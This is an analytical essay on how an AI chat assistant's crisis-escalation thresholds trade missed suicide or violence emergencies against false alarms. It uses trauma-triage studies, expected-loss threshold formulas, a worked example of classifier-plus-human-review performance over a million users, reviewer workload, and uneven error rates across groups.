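Under-triage caused no meaningful delay for patients with heart attacks. Nurses in these departments follow a protocol for getting an ECG quickly, and doctors or nurses typically ordered one within five minutes, whatever the patient's triage level. An assistant can similarly limit the damage from its mistakes by taking a quick step regardless of urgency level, such as giving crisis-line details to everyone who raises suicide.

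Most of the evidence on deaths concerns physical injuries. Ambulance crews must decide whether to take an injured person to an ordinary hospital or to a trauma centre, which has surgeons ready for serious injuries. In *Right patient to the right place*, 20% of under-triaged patients died in hospital, compared with 13% of similar patients whom crews had triaged correctly. *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma* estimates that under-triage raised a child's risk of dying within 24 hours by 3 to 6 percentage points, although only 19 of the 1,143 children died. *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* found no worse outcomes in a small group of under-triaged German patients, but these patients had all reached large trauma centres, where staff could presumably correct the mistake on arrival.

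Comparable figures for suicide and violence are hard to find, because a study would need to identify people who were in danger but whom nobody noticed. Cases like Tumbler Ridge show how terrible a miss can be, but not how often a timely alert would have changed the outcome.

### What a false alarm costs

A needless emergency visit takes up staff time and sometimes a bed, so other patients may wait longer. RCEM, the professional body for British emergency doctors, reports that Cameron, Wood and Howlett (2026) estimate one extra death for every 69 patients who wait a long time for a medical bed.

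*Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients* (Eidstø, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues, 2023) analysed 103,196 visits to a Finnish hospital. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, the odds of dying within ten days were 1.31 times as high for patients who arrived at the most crowded times as for those at the least crowded times. The study left out the most critical patients, because staff treat them first however full the department is. Crowding is more dangerous for people who are seriously ill but look as if they can wait.

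However, *Emergency department crowding and mortality in 14 Swedish emergency departments* found no clear link between crowding and deaths within 30 days. Over-triage is also only one cause of crowding. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* identifies patients waiting for a ward bed as one of the most significant causes. So needless referrals can probably lead to deaths, but nobody can say how many.

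False alarms matter most when help is scarcest. *Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* (Neeki, DuMontier and colleagues, 2021) compares two terrorist attacks. After the 2005 London bombings, teams that included doctors over-triaged 35% of casualties, and 15% of the critically injured died. After the 2001 World Trade Center attack, 70% of casualties were over-triaged, and 38% of the critically injured died. The attacks were too different for over-triage to explain the whole difference in death rates, but ambulance crews and surgeons who are busy with minor injuries can't treat anyone else.

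When an assistant escalates a conversation wrongly, the user may suffer too. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience that emergency intervention without consent can be fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Saleh and colleagues (2018) found signs of mental illness in about 23% of the people American police killed in 2015. That figure doesn't show how risky a single welfare visit is, because most visits end without injury and nobody counts them all.

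Involuntary psychiatric admission can also do harm. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied people whom doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had assessed for it. Some doctors admit more readily than others, and patients don't choose their doctor, so the researchers could compare similar patients who were and weren't admitted. In cases where doctors might reasonably disagree, admission nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The result doesn't apply to patients whom almost any doctor would admit, but an assistant's uncertain cases may be closer to those on which doctors might disagree.

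A bad response can also make people hide the next crisis. Blanchard and Farber (2020) surveyed 66 therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist, and about 70% gave fear of practical consequences, mainly hospitalization, as a reason. Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people who had been through involuntary admission. Most said it had damaged their trust, and some had since kept suicidal thoughts to themselves. Both samples are small, and neither study concerns chatbots, but they suggest that false alarms can lead to missed emergencies later.

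### The error rates that trauma systems accept

*National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives targets for both errors in American ambulance services. Crews should miss no more than 5% of seriously injured patients and keep over-triage at or below 35%. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, and trauma systems tolerate more over-triage because they consider avoidable deaths worse than wasted resources. One study cited in the guideline found that seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital at a top-level trauma centre than at an ordinary hospital.

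Few systems come close to the target for misses. A review cited in the guideline found under-triage of 14% to 34%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* notes that the Dutch limit is looser, at 10%, but that no trauma system in which all hospitals take part meets either limit with acceptable over-triage. Very high over-triage can become routine. In *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*, 81% to 95% of the children for whom hospitals called a trauma team did not have severe injuries.

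Percentages like these can mislead because researchers count over-triage in two ways. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) studied 281,268 injured adults in Ontario. Only 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went straight to a trauma centre, but they made up 52.9% of all patients who arrived at trauma centres directly. A developer could likewise report that its classifier wrongly flags only 1% of users, even if most of the people it flags are in no danger.

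Ontario's crews also missed 63.5% of severely injured patients, perhaps partly because many places are far from a trauma centre. New triage rules immediately cut under-triage by 15.2%, but under-triage then grew by 2.4% a year. At that rate, after five years it would be $0.848 \times 1.024^5 \approx 95\%$ of its old level, and most of the improvement would be gone. Developers should therefore keep measuring misses after setting a threshold.

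Better judgement can reduce both missed emergencies and false alarms. Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009), in *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, found that anaesthetists in Oslo under-triaged 2% of patients and over-triaged 35%, while paramedics under-triaged 17% and over-triaged 66%. The two groups may have seen different patients, but an assistant could gain a similar advantage by asking a well-chosen follow-up question.

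### The threshold rule

Suppose a user is in danger with probability $p$. Let $C_{under}$ be the loss if the company fails to escalate a true case, and $C_{over}$ the loss if it escalates a false one, each compared with making the right choice. The expected loss is $(1-p)\,C_{over}$ if it escalates and $p\,C_{under}$ if it doesn't. Escalating is better when

$$p\,C_{under} > (1-p)\,C_{over}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_{over}}{C_{over} + C_{under}}$$

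If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 5 times worse, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

$C_{under}$ includes only the harm that escalation would have prevented. Suppose a death is 1,000 times worse than a needless police visit, but a visit prevents only one death in 50. A missed emergency then counts as 20 times worse than a needless visit, which raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 5%. If some visits make a real emergency worse, the threshold should be higher still.

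Each action therefore needs its own threshold. The ratios below are invented, but their order should hold.

| Action | How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one direct question | 300 | 0.3% |
| Send the conversation to a human reviewer | 100 | 1% |
| Alert a contact the user chose | 20 | 5% |
| Send police or an ambulance without consent | 5 | 17% |

The assistant can thus ask gentle questions fairly often, but police calls should be rare. Even a needless question does some harm, and if a missed emergency were 1,000 times worse, the threshold for asking would be a 0.1% risk. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is above the threshold, so the assistant would have to ask every user about suicide every week. Most people would reject that, so they must think the ratio is lower, or that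 nobody would take such a question seriously and it would prevent very little.

Hospitals can compare a ratio like this with the effect of changing a rule. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* examined when a Swiss hospital should call its trauma team. Calling the team for low consciousness only below a score of 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, instead of below 14, would have avoided 28 needless calls but missed 9 more seriously injured patients, or about 3 calls avoided per additional miss. No longer calling the team just because someone had been in a car or truck crash would have avoided 257 needless calls and missed 8 more patients, or about 32 per additional miss. A hospital that considers a miss 20 times worse than a needless call should therefore keep the consciousness rule and drop the crash rule.

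The rule works only if $p$ is calibrated. For example, about 5% of the users assigned a 5% chance of danger should turn out to be in danger. A raw classifier score of 0.05 may not mean a 5% chance, so a developer has to compare scores with outcomes or clinicians' judgements before choosing a threshold.

### One million users

Suppose 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15%, are at risk in a given week. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1,350 of them, along with 9,985 of the 998,500 who are not at risk. Its positive predictive value is 1,350 / 11,335, or about 12%. A human reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity then checks every flag, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the classifier's.

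| | Classifier alone | Classifier and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 1,350 | 1,215 |
| True cases missed | 150 | 285 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 499 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 71% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 81% |

The reviewer removes 95% of the false alarms, but nearly doubles the number of misses.

The same calculation is easier to adapt to other groups with likelihood ratios, which Newgard and colleagues use because they don't depend on how common serious injury is. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, and a positive result multiplies the odds of danger by it. The classifier's ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 and the reviewer's is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds start at 0.0015 / 0.9985, so after both positive results they are

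$$\frac{0.0015}{0.9985} \times 90 \times 18 \approx 2.4$$

which is a probability of 71%. In a mental health app where 5% of users were at risk, the classifier's flag alone would mean a probability of 83%. The same flag can therefore justify an alert in one product and only a question in another.

Under the thresholds in the earlier table, the classifier's 12% is high enough for a question, a review or an alert to a chosen contact, but not for a police call. The 71% after review is above all four thresholds. Even then, a police visit might not help, and the 988 policy of seeking the person's cooperation first would still apply.

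Of the 9,621 users whom the reviewer dismisses, 135 (1.4%) are at risk. That is about nine times the base rate and well above the threshold for asking a question. "Dismissed" should therefore mean only that nobody outside the conversation needs to know, and the assistant should still check on the user.

*Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma* compares triage tools by net clinical benefit, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. The usual method divides the number of false alarms by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, then subtracts the result from the number of true cases found. If a miss is 100 times worse, the classifier scores 1,350 − 9,985/100 ≈ 1,250 alone and 1,215 − 499/100 ≈ 1,210 with a reviewer, so the review does slightly more harm than good. If a miss is only 5 times worse, the classifier scores −647 alone, which is worse than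 doing nothing, and 1,115 with a reviewer. The two scores are equal when a miss is about 70 times worse. So the assistant shouldn't wait for a reviewer before asking a question, but a company should never call the police based on the classifier alone.

### When the errors are not independent

A classifier and a reviewer who read the same words will often make the same mistakes. A dark short story written in the first person could fool both. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 30% of the false flags instead of 5%, 2,996 false alarms would remain after review, and the positive predictive value would fall from 71% to 29%. In the worst case, the reviewer would confirm every flag, and the positive predictive value would stay at 12%, the same as before review.

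Shared errors affect true cases differently. The classifier probably flags the people who express their danger most plainly, and the reviewer will find those easier to recognise too. If the reviewer confirmed 98% of them, overall sensitivity would be 88% instead of 81%. But both would miss people who only hint at danger, and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases can't recover anyone the classifier missed.

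A company should measure a reviewer's accuracy on conversations that the classifier has already flagged, because accuracy on ordinary messages will overstate how well the reviewer handles flagged ones. It can also make the reviewer less likely to repeat the classifier's errors by providing new evidence, such as the earlier conversation or the user's answer to a direct question. A second classifier trained on the same data would add much less.

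The example's 99% specificity is also optimistic. Farinhas and colleagues' best model wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe messages. If the example's classifier wrongly flagged the same share of users, its positive predictive value would be about 4%. At the same 90% sensitivity, a small general-purpose model, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, wrongly flagged 82% of safe messages.

Those figures are for single messages. If someone sends 50 harmless messages a week, keeping their weekly chance of a false flag to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 5,000 per message, assuming independent errors. The test messages came from therapy conversations, which are harder to classify than requests for recipes, so the error rate in ordinary use should be lower. But it would have to be more than a hundred times lower to meet that target.

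Catching the last few cases produces disproportionately many false alarms. Raising the sensitivity of Farinhas and colleagues' best model from 90% to 95% increased its false-positive rate to 5.4%. Among the million users, that would find 75 more people at risk and wrongly flag about 23,000 more, or roughly 300 false alarms for each extra true case. The exact number is uncertain because the test included so few unsafe messages. By the ratios in the earlier table, the change would be barely justified if the assistant responds to a flag by asking a question, and would produce far too many false alarms for any other response.

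### Who pays for each error

A missed emergency mostly harms the person in danger, along with their family or anyone they attack. False alarms reduce the user's privacy and trust, and take up crisis counsellors' and police officers' time that other people need. The company that chooses the threshold bears only part of the harm from either error.

Liability makes this imbalance worse. A company that misses a suicidal user may face a lawsuit and bad publicity, but it loses almost nothing by showing a novelist a crisis-line number, because somebody else pays the counsellor if the novelist calls. Doctors respond to similar incentives. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering tests that patients didn't need.

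The cheapest way for a chat company to protect itself is to show a hotline number in every sad conversation. Human review costs money, so the company could easily refer too many people to hotlines and review too few cases. A legal standard that required the response to suit the level of danger would correct this better than one that only required the company to show a number.

Reviewers' time limits how many flags a service can check. If each of the 11,335 weekly flags per million users takes five minutes to review, the work takes about 945 hours a week, or 24 full-time staff. A service with a billion users would need 24,000 staff, or about 67,000 if the false-positive rate were 3.1%. Companies will be tempted to raise the threshold for review until the work fits the staff they have, which in effect gives less weight to missed emergencies.

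Too many flags also delay help for true cases. If flags arrive at random and one reviewer takes an average of $s$ minutes over each, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as

$$s \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

where $u$ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With five-minute reviews, the wait is 20 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes for one who is busy 95% of the time. A large team sharing one queue does much better, but its waits also rise steeply as it nears full capacity. Taking the most urgent flags first helps, provided the classifier can tell which they are.

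Tired or bored reviewers also miss true cases, particularly when they are rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a conversation is a different task, but a reviewer who has just dismissed 40 harmless flags in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly. Companies could measure this by adding known true cases to the queue.

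### Errors that fall unevenly

A system can have a low average error rate and still work badly for one group. If a tenth of the people at risk wrote in a dialect that a classifier handled poorly, the classifier could miss 40% of them and still reach 90% sensitivity overall by finding 93% of the others at risk.

Human triage misses emergencies too. In Norway in 2023, hospitals under-triaged 29.7% of severely injured women and 21.7% of men, according to *The Norwegian national trauma registry*. Of the 38 under-triaged patients who died, 36 were over 64, and nearly all had been hurt in low-energy falls, which look less alarming than a car crash. An assistant could make a similar mistake with an older man who calmly mentions that he has been putting his affairs in order.

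The SGEM (2025), an emergency medicine review site, discusses a study of more than a million children's emergency visits. Children from several minority groups were more likely than white children to be under-triaged, and also more likely to be over-triaged. Changing the threshold would reduce one error but increase the other, so reducing both requires assessing these children more accurately.

Language models can add their own errors. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers for offensive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Rai and colleagues (2024) found that models that detected signs of depression in white Americans' Facebook posts worked much less well on Black Americans' posts, even when the researchers trained them only on Black users' posts. A system with both faults would overestimate the risk of violence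 from Black users who write in African American English, while missing signs of depression in them.

Even with health records, models can be much less accurate at predicting suicide for some groups. Coley and colleagues (2021) tested models that predicted suicide after mental health visits. The area under the curve was about 0.83 for white patients but 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who have a high suicide rate in the United States.

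Errors can harm some groups more than others even where the error rates are the same. If a police visit is more dangerous for a Black user, $C_{over}$ is higher for that user, and the rule gives a higher threshold. But a company that acted on this would wait longer before helping Black users in danger, and it would have to record or guess their race. A better solution is to change the action, either by asking more questions or by sending a mental health team, where one exists, instead of armed officers. Developers should also report the rates of both errors by language, dialect and age group, using test conversations so that they don't have to collect users' personal details.

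### Can such losses share one scale?

Any company that acts at some level of certainty has already weighed missed emergencies against false alarms, even if it may seem absurd to compare a death with a frightening police visit or a lost confidant. A threshold of $t$ implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm, so a company that alerts the police at 17% is treating a miss as about five times as bad, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. If the company states this ratio, other people can dispute it.

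False alarms can also cause missed emergencies. Suppose 2% of people who get a needless police visit later have a crisis, and the visit makes 30% of them hide it. Each false alarm then causes an average of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 future misses. If those misses are as bad as present ones, a miss can be at most about 167 times as bad as a false alarm, even for someone who cares only about preventing deaths. These percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones.

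A stronger objection is that some false alarms wrong a person, and benefits to other people don't cancel that wrong. If an alert tells an abusive father what his teenage daughter told a chatbot, she has been wronged even if such alerts do more good than harm on average. The rule can't represent this well, so designers should first set fixed limits, such as never alerting a possible abuser, and then apply thresholds only to the actions those limits allow.

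The company also doesn't need an exact ratio. If reasonable people think a miss is between 20 and 200 times worse than a needless alert to a chosen contact, the threshold is between 0.5% and 5%. In the million-user example, users flagged by both the classifier and the reviewer have a 71% chance of being at risk, and users the classifier didn't flag have a chance of about 0.015%. People anywhere in that range of opinion would alert a contact for the first group and not for the second. They would disagree about users the classifier flagged but the reviewer dismissed, who have a 1.4% chance, and asking the user a question could settle many of those cases.
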